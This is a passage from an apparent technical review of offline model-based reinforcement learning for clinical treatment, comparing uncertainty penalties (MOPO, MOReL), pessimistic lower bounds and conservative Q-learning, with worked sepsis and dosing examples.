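Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues developed a similar method, *MOReL* (2020), at the same time, but with a hard cutoff. They classify each combination of state and treatment as known or unknown. A combination is known if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to lie within a chosen distance of the true ones. When a rollout reaches an unknown combination, the program moves the simulated patient to an artificial state called HALT, which has a heavy loss and no exit.

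In practice nobody can guarantee that distance for a neural network, so Kidambi and colleagues use the disagreement within an ensemble. They treat a combination as unknown if the predictions of the two networks that differ most are further apart than a threshold. They report the best result on 12 of 20 benchmark data sets from simulated robots, while the best earlier method led on 5.

The two rules can lead to different treatments. Suppose one plan has a predicted survival of 0.90 but includes a single poorly recorded step with a penalty of 0.15, while a second plan uses only common treatments and has a predicted survival of 0.70. MOPO chooses the first plan because its penalised score is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the second. If the poorly recorded step counts as unknown, MOReL stops the rollout there and chooses the second plan. MOReL's choice gives a survival rate 10 percentage points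 lower than MOPO's if the first plan's true survival is 80%, but 20 points higher if it is only 50%.

Yu and colleagues regard a gradual penalty's flexibility as an advantage because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But a large enough error in the predicted reward can outweigh a gradual penalty, whereas crossing a threshold ends the rollout, so later predicted rewards can't make up for it. A threshold also treats all combinations that pass it alike. If the limit on u in the three-dose example were 0.2, the low and medium doses would both pass and would be ranked only by their raw estimates.

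In MOReL's theory, the loss relative to the best policy depends on how soon patients under that best policy would enter unknown territory, with later entries discounted. Discounting makes little difference over a hospital stay. With γ at 0.99, a patient who enters unknown territory at the twelfth step still counts 89% as much as one who starts there. The loss therefore depends mostly on the share of patients for whom the best treatment is ever a poorly recorded one. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, by constructing cases in which every method that learns only from the records does worse than the best policy by nearly as much as their bound allows.

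### Why one good policy in the records can be enough

MOPO and MOReL established the pattern in 2020. Later methods have extended it, such as *POLAR* (2025), which applies a penalised reward to treatment policies that depend on a patient's whole history. Both 2020 guarantees require the model's full set of next-state probabilities to be close to the truth wherever the method relies on the model. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 describe results that require much weaker assumptions, and the simplest of these results concern a single decision.

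*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options. The first has a true average reward of 1 and appears in every record but one. The second has a true average reward of 0 and appears only once. Individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the option with the higher recorded average will sometimes pick the second because its only result happened to be high. The planner's average loss is at least 0.075 however many records there are, because every additional record is of the first option.

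The remedy is to choose by a lower confidence bound, which is the recorded average minus a margin for error. For A options, n recorded cases of the option in question and a failure probability of δ, Chen and colleagues use the margin

b = √(2 ln(4A/δ)/n)

which has the form λu with u = 1/√n. With two options and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.19 for the option with one case and 0.10 for an option with 1,000. The second option now wins only if its single result exceeds about 4.1, which happens roughly once in 46,000 tries.

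The same idea can be applied to the three doses, where each outcome is either 0 or 1. A margin that holds for all three doses at once with 95% confidence corresponds to a λ of about 1.55. The scores become 0.72, 0.69 and 0.23, so the planner picks the low dose. With this guarantee, it gives up 3 percentage points of real benefit because 100 cases are too few to show that the medium dose is better.

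Jiang and Xie give a short proof of why this rule works. Let R(a) be the true average result of treatment a, and R⁻(a) its lower bound. If a* is the best treatment and â the one with the highest lower bound, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The first inequality holds because â is at least as good as its lower bound, and the second because no treatment has a higher lower bound than â. The right-hand side involves only the best treatment, so the loss is at most the amount by which the method underestimates that treatment. This limit holds however poorly the records cover the other treatments, as long as their lower bounds are valid.

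A planner that uses raw estimates without a penalty has no such protection. It needs good records for every treatment, since an error in any one estimate can lead to a bad choice. This requirement, called all-policy coverage, can become impossible to meet when a plan involves several decisions. Jiang and Xie describe the extreme case of a tree in which every sequence of treatments leads to a different state. With 25 treatments and 12 steps, there are about 60 quadrillion sequences, too many for any set of records to cover.

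Pessimism replaces this requirement with single-policy coverage, which requires good records only for the states and treatments that one good policy would reach. Yin and colleagues call it arguably the weakest assumption under which a method can accurately learn the best achievable value. Chen and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C\*. For each combination of state and treatment, they divide how often the best policy reaches it by how often it appears in the records, and C\* is the largest of these ratios. In the three-dose example, the best policy always gives the medium dose, which makes up 100 of the 504 records, so C\* is about 5. The figure for all policies was 126 because so few records contain the high dose.

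A method that combines single steps can assemble a good course of treatment even if no patient received all of it. Suppose that in every state clinicians give the best treatment 20% of the time, independently at each of 12 steps. Only about 4 patients in a billion would receive the best treatment throughout, but the records could still cover each step well, as long as they include the states that the best treatments lead to.

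If the records don't cover the best policy, the learned policy is compared with the best one they do cover. Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee is still meaningful, because any well-covered policy can replace the best one in the proof. But if no clinician had ever given an early vasopressor to a certain kind of patient, a pessimistic method would not recommend it for them, even if it were the best treatment.

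### Carrying the bound through many steps

For a sequence of decisions, Chen and colleagues describe a method called VI-LCB. It estimates the next-state probabilities by counting, as the AI Clinician did, then calculates the Q-values with a margin for error b subtracted at each step:

Q(s,a) = max{r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s,a) × V(s′) − b(s,a), 0}

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here, so no value can fall below zero. A treatment with no records gets a margin as large as the highest possible value, which lowers its Q-value to zero.

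The simple version of the margin depends only on the number of cases. The refined version, named after Bernstein's inequality, also uses the spread in the values of the next states. For a treatment with 100 cases and values between 0 and 1, the simple margin is about 1/√100, or 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the patients all moved to states of nearly equal value, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the refined margin is 0.02/√100 plus 1/100, or about 0.012. It is smaller because uncertainty about which state follows hardly affects the decision when the possible states are equally good.

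Tables of counts don't suit continuous measurements, and for these the best-understood case is a linear model. It describes each combination of state and treatment with a list of d numbers, φ(s,a), called features, and assumes that the rewards and the next-state probabilities are linear in them. The usual penalty is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ

where the sum runs over all the records, I is the identity matrix and β plays the part of λ. Λ is a tally of the directions in which the recorded features point. If each combination has a feature of its own, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), which is almost the count-based penalty again.

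A linear model's penalty differs from a table's when treatment combinations share features. Suppose one feature marks fluids and another marks vasopressors, and that 300 patients received only fluids, 50 received only vasopressors and none received both. A table would give the combined treatment the maximum penalty because it has no data on it. In the linear model, the penalty for the combination is β × √(1/301 + 1/51), or 0.15β, barely more than the 0.14β for vasopressors alone. Jiang and Xie explain that coverage in a linear model only requires the records to contain the feature directions that a policy uses, not the exact combinations.

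That helps greatly if the effects of the two treatments add up. If they interact, the penalty is far too small for a treatment that no patient received. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey (Steier, 2025), warns against applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network, because the linear assumption then fails and the bounds can give misleading confidence.

### What the guarantee requires at clinical sample sizes

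MOPO's lower bound needs a u that is at least as large as the distance between the estimated and true probabilities. For a table of counts, standard statistics can supply one. The L1 distance is the unhalved version of the total variation distance, so it equals twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. With 750 states there are 2⁷⁵⁰ possible groups. For one group and n cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overestimate of ε/2 or more to exp(−nε²/2). Adding this up over all the groups gives

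chance that the L1 distance is at least ε ≤ 2⁷⁵⁰ × exp(−nε²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives n ≈ 1,046/ε². The L1 distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, so the bound is uninformative until a single combination of state and treatment has about 260 cases. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 105,000 cases.

The AI Clinician's training data averaged about 263 cases per state and 10.5 per combination of state and treatment, so a treatment would need nearly all the cases in an average state to pass the first threshold. Even in the busy state that Ji and colleagues describe, the most common treatment had only 161 cases.

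Recording 105,000 cases for each of the 18,750 combinations would take about 2 billion steps. At 14.42 steps per patient, that is about 136 million patients, or nearly three years of the world's sepsis cases at the 2017 rate. The treatments would also have to be spread evenly across every kind of patient. Even then, predicted and real survival could differ by up to 0.6 over 12 steps, because an L1 distance of 0.1 is a total variation distance of 0.05. Reducing that gap to 0.1 would take about 3.8 million cases per combination.

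These figures are so large partly because the bound controls the error in the estimated probability of every group of next states, while the planner uses only the average *value* of the next state. If the values are fixed in advance and lie between 0 and 1, 184 cases are enough to estimate this average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing the same accuracy through the L1 bound takes about 26,000. For the direct estimate to hold for all 18,750 combinations at once, each combination needs only 676 cases.

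However, the program calculates the values from the same records, so they aren't fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues handle this with a "leave-one-out" argument. Roughly, they compare the calculated values with those from a stand-in model that ignores the data from one state. The stand-in's values are independent of the ignored data and close enough to the calculated values for the argument to hold. Using the stand-in adds a modest amount of error.

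If the bound covers all combinations at once and the values are treated as fixed, the margin for a treatment with 161 cases is about 0.2, which is wide but informative. The learned policy in Ji and colleagues' example preferred a treatment with 6 cases, for which the margin is 1.06, more than the whole range of possible outcomes. A planner using this bound would have had no reason to choose the rare treatment over the common one.

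The sharpest general result that Chen and colleagues present concerns the total number of records. With S states, the refined version of VI-LCB comes within ε of the best policy's value if the number of recorded steps is at least of the order of

S × C\* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

apart from constants and logarithms. The number of treatments does not appear, and neither does the square of the number of states. The required total can therefore be smaller than the number of probabilities in the model, which for the AI Clinician's table is about 14 million. In that range nobody could estimate the full model accurately, yet the method can still find a good policy. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

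Even this requirement is hard to meet with clinical data. With 750 states, a discount factor that makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 14 steps, and a tolerated loss of 10% of the highest possible value, the formula gives about 1 million steps multiplied by C\*, where C\* is at least 1. The AI Clinician had about 197,000 steps, and with its actual discount factor of 0.99, the formula would give 7.5 million multiplied by C\*. This worst-case formula overstates what an ordinary problem needs, particularly one with a single reward at the end, but it also assumes that the recorded steps are independent, and steps from the same patient are not.

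Neural-network models have no counts, so these margins can't be computed for them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their u "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to choose. λ should be larger than the theory prescribes if u underestimates the true error, and smaller if u greatly overestimates it. MOReL's ensemble threshold also has to be tuned.

The penalties used in practice are therefore heuristics. They guarantee that the policy is at least as good as its penalised score only if λu exceeds the model's errors. Researchers can't confirm that condition for a treatment that few patients received, because they would need the cases that are missing from the records. They can, however, use the records to measure how thin the coverage is. Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve on current practice. Where coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting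 a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data are available.

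## How can uncertainty be measured from few patients?

Nobody can calculate a model's true error for a treatment that few patients received, so every u(s,a) used in practice is a stand-in. The table lists the main candidates. Here x is a combination of state and treatment, n(x) is its number of records, and model i in an ensemble of five predicts a normal distribution with mean μᵢ(x) and standard deviation σᵢ(x). (For a state with several measurements, the formulas combine them into one length.)

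| Measure | u(x) | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Case count | 1/√n(x) | Few records of this combination |
| Gaussian process | √ĥ(x,x), the standard deviation that remains after fitting | Few records of similar combinations |
| Largest predicted deviation | max σᵢ(x) | Variable outcomes, or a poor fit |
| Disagreement | standard deviation of μ₁(x), …, μ₅(x) | Models that give different best guesses |
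| Dropout | standard deviation of one network's predictions with random units switched off | Predictions that change when units drop out |
| Distance | min ‖x − xⱼ‖ over all records xⱼ | No recorded case close by |
| Density | −log p(x) | A small share of the records nearby |

### Counts and Gaussian processes

The count measure depends on how the designers grouped the patients. Merging the AI Clinician's 750 states into 75 would multiply the average count by ten and cut u to less than a third, even though the records would hold no more information and the patients in each group would be less alike. The measure also counts each dose separately, so 500 patients on one dose do not lower u for a slightly higher dose.

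A Gaussian process lets similar cases inform one another. It relies on a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly outcomes at two points are correlated, and calculates how much variance remains after fitting the records. Zhang and colleagues use this as one choice of u in POLAR:

u(x) = (β/σ) × √ĥ(x,x)

Here ĥ(x,x) is the remaining variance, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and β depends on the number of records and measurements. This u provably covers the model's error with high probability if the true dynamics follow a Gaussian process with the assumed kernel.

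With few patients, the variance estimate depends heavily on that kernel. Suppose the variance before any data and the noise variance are both 1. Then n records of a dose leave a variance of 1/(n + 1). If the dose has no records but a neighbouring dose has 100, the remaining variance is 1 − k² × 100/101, where k is the assumed correlation between the two doses. At k = 0.9, the 100 neighbouring records reduce the variance as much as about four records of the dose itself would. At k = 0.5, they reduce it only as much as a third of one record would. Without records of the dose itself, the data cannot show which k is right.

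For a given kernel, the remaining variance also depends only on which treatments patients received, so it stays the same however well their outcomes fit the model. Large datasets are another obstacle because an exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every record. For the AI Clinician's 197,000 steps, that means about 39 billion entries.

### Five models and two states

Most recent dynamics models are neural networks, and their uncertainty estimate u usually comes from an ensemble. The networks in it differ because each starts from different random weights and often trains on a different resample of the records. In an invented example, five networks predict a patient's mean blood pressure, in mmHg, four hours after a treatment. The data contain 2,000 records of the treatment in state A, where outcomes are noisy, and four in state B.

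| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 64, 65, 65, 65, 66 | 58, 63, 70, 76, 83 |
| Predicted standard deviations | 11, 12, 12, 12, 13 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 13 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Largest gap between two means (MOReL) | 2 | 25 |
| Both kinds combined | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| 1/√n | 0.02 | 0.50 |

MOPO's measure penalises state A three times as heavily as state B, but B should get the larger penalty. With 2,000 records and a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the typical error of A's average is only about 0.3 mmHg. The planner already accounts for variation between patients when it averages over possible next states. In state B, the narrow predicted spread may only mean that four patients happened to respond alike. A penalty based on disagreement is larger for B than for A.

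The combined measure is the standard deviation of all five predicted distributions mixed together:

u² = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

This gives 144.4 + 0.4 for state A and 9.4 + 79.6 for state B. State A still gets the larger penalty because its noise is greater than the disagreement in state B.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, keep the two parts separate and penalise only the disagreement. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show in a small example that disagreement rises where data are missing. They trained an ensemble on records of choices between two options, in which nobody had picked the second. Disagreement was about ten times as high for the second option as for the first. In their robot data, disagreement was also higher for rarely seen combinations.

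### Why models can agree and still be wrong

A tenfold difference between plenty of data and none is modest, and disagreement can be much lower than that. Suppose patients in the records received a vasopressor at doses up to 0.2 µg per kg per minute, and blood pressure rose in proportion to the dose. Five models fit straight lines with slopes of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 mmHg per unit of dose. At a dose of 0.5, they predict rises of 49 to 51 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the drug's real effect levels off at 20 mmHg, all five are wrong by about 30. They agree because they all assume a straight line, and no recorded dose is high enough to show that this assumption is wrong.

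Resampling the records can make the worst estimate look the most certain. In the earlier three-dose example, all four patients on the high dose became stable, although the true chance was 0.60. Every resample that includes any of these patients contains only successes for the high dose, so every model that estimates the chance by counting gives 1.00. The disagreement between models is zero for the high dose, 0.02 for the low dose and 0.04 for the medium dose, so no value of λ would stop the planner from choosing the high dose. Neural networks with different starting weights would probably disagree somewhat more, but none of that disagreement would come from the resampling.

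Ensemble models also share parts to save computing time. The five models of Li and colleagues use a shared network to process the history and differ only in their final layers. Singh (2026) points out in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that they can disagree only about information that the shared network passes on. In a patient model, the shared network might drop kidney function because it hardly affected the response to ordinary doses. All five models would then miss its effect at a high dose.

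Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation. It switches off a random share of a network's units, usually during training to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on during prediction, repeated runs give slightly different predictions, and their spread serves as u. Li and colleagues mention MOUP, which combines dropout with an ensemble.

The spread of predictions under dropout depends heavily on the chosen dropout rate. In the simplest case, a prediction m passes through a single unit that stays on with probability q, and the program rescales the output to keep its average at m. The standard deviation is then m × √((1 − q)/q). With q = 0.9 and a predicted rise of 12 mmHg, that is 4 mmHg, whether the network learned from four patients or 4,000. In a full network, the data affect the spread because training changes how strongly the prediction depends on each unit, but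 nothing makes the spread shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients.

### Distance and density

Distance to the nearest recorded case does not depend on the dynamics model, but it does depend on how someone chooses to scale the variables. Suppose each patient has 48 measurements plus a dose, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A recorded patient with identical measurements and a dose 2 standard deviations away is at a distance of 2.0. Another who received the same dose but differs by 0.3 in every measurement is at a distance of 2.1. The first patient counts as nearer, but their very different dose makes them poor evidence about the treatment in question. A single matching record also reduces the distance to zero, so a dose with one matching patient looks as safe as a dose with 400. Using the tenth-nearest case would correct that, but not the scaling problem.

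Density estimates describe how common a combination is across the whole data set. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, compared five kinds on records of patients with heart pumps and on simulated robots:

- Kernel density estimation puts a small bump K on each of the N records and averages the bumps, so p(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x − xⱼ).
- A normalising flow learns a reversible map f that turns the records into a standard normal distribution. Then log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p₀ is the normal density and the second term corrects for how much the map stretches the space around x.
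- A neural differential equation moves each point gradually from the normal distribution to its place among the records, at a velocity v. It adds up the stretching along the way, so log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫ Tr(∂v/∂z) dt, where z₀ is the starting point.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from the records step by step. It gives only an estimated lower bound on log p(x), and a full calculation takes about 1,000 steps, so the researchers used a subset of the steps (20 to 50, for example).
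- A variational autoencoder compresses each record to a short code and reconstructs it, which also gives a lower bound on log p(x).

They turn the density into a penalty between 0 and 1:

u = tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ′,a), 0))

The density is computed jointly for the predicted next state ŝ′ and the treatment a. The threshold τ is set so that 1% of ordinary validation records fall below it. The penalty is 0.46 when the log density is 0.5 below the threshold and 0.995 when it is 3 below. With many measurements, the penalty is close to an on-off switch, because even ordinary draws from a 48-variable normal distribution have log densities with a standard deviation of about 5.

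A density is a share of the records, so it does not show how many patients received a treatment. A treatment with a density of 1% has 5 patients in a data set of 500 and 500 patients in a data set of 50,000, where the standard error is ten times smaller.

Rarity also does not measure prediction error, which depends on whether the response follows a simple pattern and whether the model has the right form. A model can therefore predict some rare combinations well and some common ones badly. To connect rarity to error, Tumay and colleagues assume that the model's error is at most a constant times the average penalty, plus a small remainder. The penalty is zero wherever the density stays above the threshold, so the assumption requires the dynamics model to be nearly correct there.

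One test of the estimators added random shifts to real records and checked whether the density could separate the shifted records from the originals. On the heart-pump data, the neural differential equation did best, though the others were close, and it also gave the highest reward of the density penalties tried there. The test shows that the estimators can detect implausible measurements, which is easier than predicting where a dynamics model will be wrong.

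Better detection of shifted records did not always lead to a better policy. On data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the normalising flow was best at detection, but the policy trained with it scored 95.5, about the same as the underlying method without a density penalty (95.2). The diffusion model was much worse at detection, yet its policy scored 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's low density estimates kept the penalty near its maximum almost everywhere. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since there were three training runs and the flow's scores had a standard deviation of about 30.

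### Which measures tracked the real errors?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of ensemble measures in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used simulated robots, which a program can put into any state to see what an action really does. This let them compare u with the true error, which they measured as the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state.

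In one test, they trained ensembles on data from one policy and measured the errors on data from other policies. In the other, they trained policies without a penalty so the search could exploit the model, kept the five whose scores the model overestimated most, and replayed all their simulated steps in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between u and the true error, which is 1 if the cases fall in the same order on both and 0 if the two are unrelated. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot.

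| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies | Hopper, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting | Hopper, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Combined variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
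| One model against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The last two measures compare whole predicted distributions. One is the variance of the log-likelihoods that the models assign to a sampled next state. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between one model's distribution and the combined distribution of the others. Both did badly. The combined standard deviation was best or joint best throughout, but it beat MOPO's choice by only 0.03 to 0.08. For HalfCheetah, every useful measure did much worse on the exploiting policies, where it matters most for planning.

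Lu and colleagues also tested whether the measures could detect the worst 10% of simulated steps. When "worst" meant having the largest prediction errors, one of these steps had a higher combined standard deviation than an ordinary step 90% of the time. When it meant being furthest from any recorded case, the figure was 79%. They conclude that the measures can indicate low uncertainty for cases far from the data. One known cause is that a network may represent very different inputs almost identically. Lu and colleagues see a possible advantage in this low uncertainty, because a policy can benefit from unfamiliar states that the model still predicts correctly. They could check which predictions were correct by using a simulator, but the same check isn't possible for patients because their treatment can't be rerun.

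These rankings come only from deterministic robot benchmarks, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the data contain nothing like state A. Any spread a model predicts on these benchmarks reflects its own poor fit, so MOPO's measure and the combined one can track errors well. With patients, both would also pick up ordinary variation in outcomes, and the rankings could change.

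### Is the uncertainty the right size?

An uncertainty measure can rank a model's errors correctly and still be far too small to give a lower bound on a policy's value. A model's uncertainty is calibrated if it matches the actual size of the errors. If the model's predictions are calibrated normal distributions, about 68% of true values lie within one predicted standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

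Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a single model could do the job of an ensemble. An autoregressive model predicts the measurements one after another, each given the ones before:

p(s′ | s,a) = p(s′₁ | s,a) × p(s′₂ | s′₁,s,a) × …

This would make it easier for a patient model to learn that mean blood pressure lies between the systolic and diastolic values. Calibration was measured by calculating the share of each predicted distribution that lay below the true value. If the model is calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest departure from an even spread, so a lower value means better calibration.

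On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, this statistic was 0.056 for the autoregressive model, 0.117 for an ordinary single network and 0.233 for an ensemble. The ensemble predicted too much uncertainty. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each network's spread was already about right, so adding the disagreement between networks made the total too large. But for predictions ten steps ahead, the autoregressive model was less well calibrated than the ensemble on three of the four data sets.

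The policies trained with the autoregressive model still did better on three data sets (67.0 against 14.1 on the half-trained policy's data) and about equally well on the fourth. Benechehab and colleagues think one-step errors matter most for the kind of policy learning they used. But they tested only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and they picked the best policy from each run by its real score, which is impossible with patients. They also used the single model's predicted standard deviation as u, which in a clinical setting would penalise state A again.

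Singh found the opposite problem in the ensemble of Li and colleagues, which underestimated its uncertainty. Li and colleagues had reported that disagreement among the ensemble's models closely followed the prediction error on a four-legged robot. Singh confirmed that this disagreement ranks the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread would have to be about 17 times larger to cover the expected 68%.

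Coverage was low partly because the program feeds the average prediction back to all five models at every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. Even after a single step, the errors were larger than the spread implied. This matters more for a penalty because the lower bound adds up one-step errors.

Here u is too small by a factor that grows with the length of the rollout, so a single larger λ would not correct it. Rescaling the spread separately for each length restored 68% coverage on held-out recordings but not 95% coverage, so large errors remained more common than the spread implied. Singh used ten 20-second recordings from one robot and trained no policies, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

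The predicted standard deviations had a separate fault. During training, the program draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and squares its distance from the true value y. On average this gives

(y − μ)² + σ²

which is smallest at σ = 0. Training therefore pushes the predicted noise towards zero however noisy the data are. The usual loss for a normal distribution, log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. Li and colleagues had taken the low predicted noise as a sign that the robot's environment was predictable.

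Clinical studies have also measured calibration, but for forecasts of what happens under existing care. *Physiology as Topology* (2026) reports an average gap of 7.5 percentage points between an intensive care forecasting model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 3.1 points. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here 1.4, before converting them into probabilities. With two possible outcomes, a probability of 88% becomes 81%. The remaining overconfidence was greatest when evidence from different organs conflicted or the patient was deteriorating. Using the same constant for all predictions cannot correct an error that is confined to certain patients.

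Averages can also hide errors about rare treatments. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports that the ratio of observed to expected events was close to 1 for every type of event examined. The flawed three-dose model would also pass that test, with a ratio of 0.99 for new patients on the same mix of doses.

Confidence intervals around simulated results can be similarly misleading. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* calculates its intervals from 1,000 resamples of the patients while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The intervals show how much the results depend on which patients were sampled, but not whether a model trained on different records would predict something different. Including that uncertainty would require refitting the model to each resample. Even then, a treatment's outcome would look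 certain if the few recorded patients who received it all did well.

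## What do conservative value estimates do, and how have they fared on clinical data?

An uncertainty penalty needs an estimate of the model's error, and with few patients that estimate is often poor. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither this estimate nor a learned dynamics model. It trains a neural network to predict Q-values directly from the recorded steps, while holding down the Q-values of treatments that look good but rarely appear in the records. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method, which is designed to produce estimates that are a lower bound on the true values. Researchers have since applied CQL to records of insulin, sedatives, steroids, ventilators and liver transplants.

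### One step of conservative Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning compares each Q(s,a) with a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and reduces the squared difference. The target includes the highest Q-value in the next state, so overestimates spread here too. CQL adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded treatment)] + squared error

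The average is over the recorded steps, and the sum is over every possible treatment a. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum, so it depends most on the highest Q-values. Reducing the bracketed term therefore lowers the highest Q-values and raises those of the treatments clinicians gave. The weight α sets the strength of this penalty, as λ does for an uncertainty penalty.

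In the three-dose example, the gradient of the bracket with respect to each dose's value Q(a) is the dose's "softmax share", exp Q(a)/Σ exp Q, minus its share of the recorded patients.

| Dose | Q-value | Softmax share | Recorded share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.79 | −0.49 |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 | +0.37 |

Training moves each Q-value against its gradient. A step of 0.1 times the gradient changes the three values to 0.85, 0.83 and 0.96, raising the value of the common dose and lowering the other two. The high dose still has the highest value, but more steps would lower it further.

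The squared error pulls each Q-value back towards the average outcome in the records. If every dose has its own Q-value, the two pulls balance where

Q(a) = recorded average − (α/2) × (softmax share ÷ recorded share − 1)

The softmax shares depend on the Q-values, so a program has to solve for both together. The results for three values of α are:

| Dose | α = 0 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.1 | True chance |
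|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.64 | −0.05 | 0.60 |

With no penalty, the planner picks the high dose. At α = 0.02 it picks the medium dose, which is the best, and at α = 0.1 it picks the low dose. It picks the medium dose for any α between about 0.008 and 0.054.

At α = 0.1, CQL lowers the medium dose's estimated value by 5 percentage points even though 100 patients received it. The penalty depends on the share of patients who received a dose, not the number. If a hospital collected a hundred times as many records with the same proportions and results, every figure in the table would stay the same, and CQL at α = 0.1 would still choose the low dose, even with 10,000 medium-dose patients on record. A penalty of 0.6/√n on the medium dose would instead fall from 0.06 to 0.006, and a planner using it would correctly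 choose the medium dose.

The gradients in the first table also add up to zero, because both columns of shares add up to 1. CQL therefore shifts value from rare treatments to common ones within a state, but it doesn't lower the estimates for a state because that state is rare. If only four patients were ever in some state, and all four received the same treatment and recovered, that treatment's recorded share would be 100%. CQL would leave the treatment's estimated value at 1.00 or slightly above, whereas the 0.6/√n penalty would subtract 0.30.

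The scale of the reward also matters. If the designers score recovery as 100 instead of 1, the Q-values become 80, 84 and 100, and the high dose gets almost all of the softmax share. The gradients are then −0.79, −0.20 and +0.99, so the first step raises the medium dose's value instead of lowering it. An α that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide for a study with different rewards.

*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) states the lower bound for the whole policy, whose expected value under the conservative Q-values is no higher than its true value. Individual Q-values can still be too high, as the low dose's is at α = 0.1. In the table, the bound holds for a policy that picks doses in proportion to their softmax shares, with an expected value of 0.66 against a true value of 0.78. It narrowly fails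 for a planner that always takes the highest Q-value, with an expected value of 0.82 against a true value of 0.80.

The high dose has the opposite fault at α = 0.1, where its estimated value is −0.05, although a chance of recovery cannot be negative. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to make CQL less pessimistic by computing each target from several consecutive recorded steps. (The λ in their title is not the penalty weight.) The resulting values are closer to those of the behaviour policy, which by itself keeps the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. They report consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL, the benchmark on which MOPO was first tested.

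### Conservative values with simulated patients

CQL learns only from steps recorded from real patients. *COMBO* (2021) applies the same idea to a mixture of recorded steps and rollouts from a learned dynamics model. Training lowers the Q-values of combinations of state and treatment that appear in the rollouts and raises the Q-values of those in the records. If a combination is equally common in both, the two effects cancel. If the current policy gives the high dose in 30% of simulated steps and clinicians gave it in 1%, the net effect is to lower its Q-value strongly.

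The method therefore needs no ensemble disagreement, predicted deviation or any other uncertainty estimate u(s,a). *COMBO* gives this as its main advantage, because such estimates can be unreliable when they come from deep networks. Unlike CQL, the method can also lower the value of a rare state, because its rollouts can reach states that the records seldom contain. The paper proves that the method's Q-values are less conservative than those of earlier methods without a dynamics model. It also reports the best results on three tasks that required behaviour not found in the data.

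But lowering value estimates based on frequency ignores whether the model is right, so the estimate for a rare treatment falls as much when the model's prediction is correct as when it is wrong. *COMBO* acknowledges two related gaps. It has no way of choosing settings from the records alone that works for every data set, and it cannot automatically adjust the mixture of recorded and simulated steps to the model's error.

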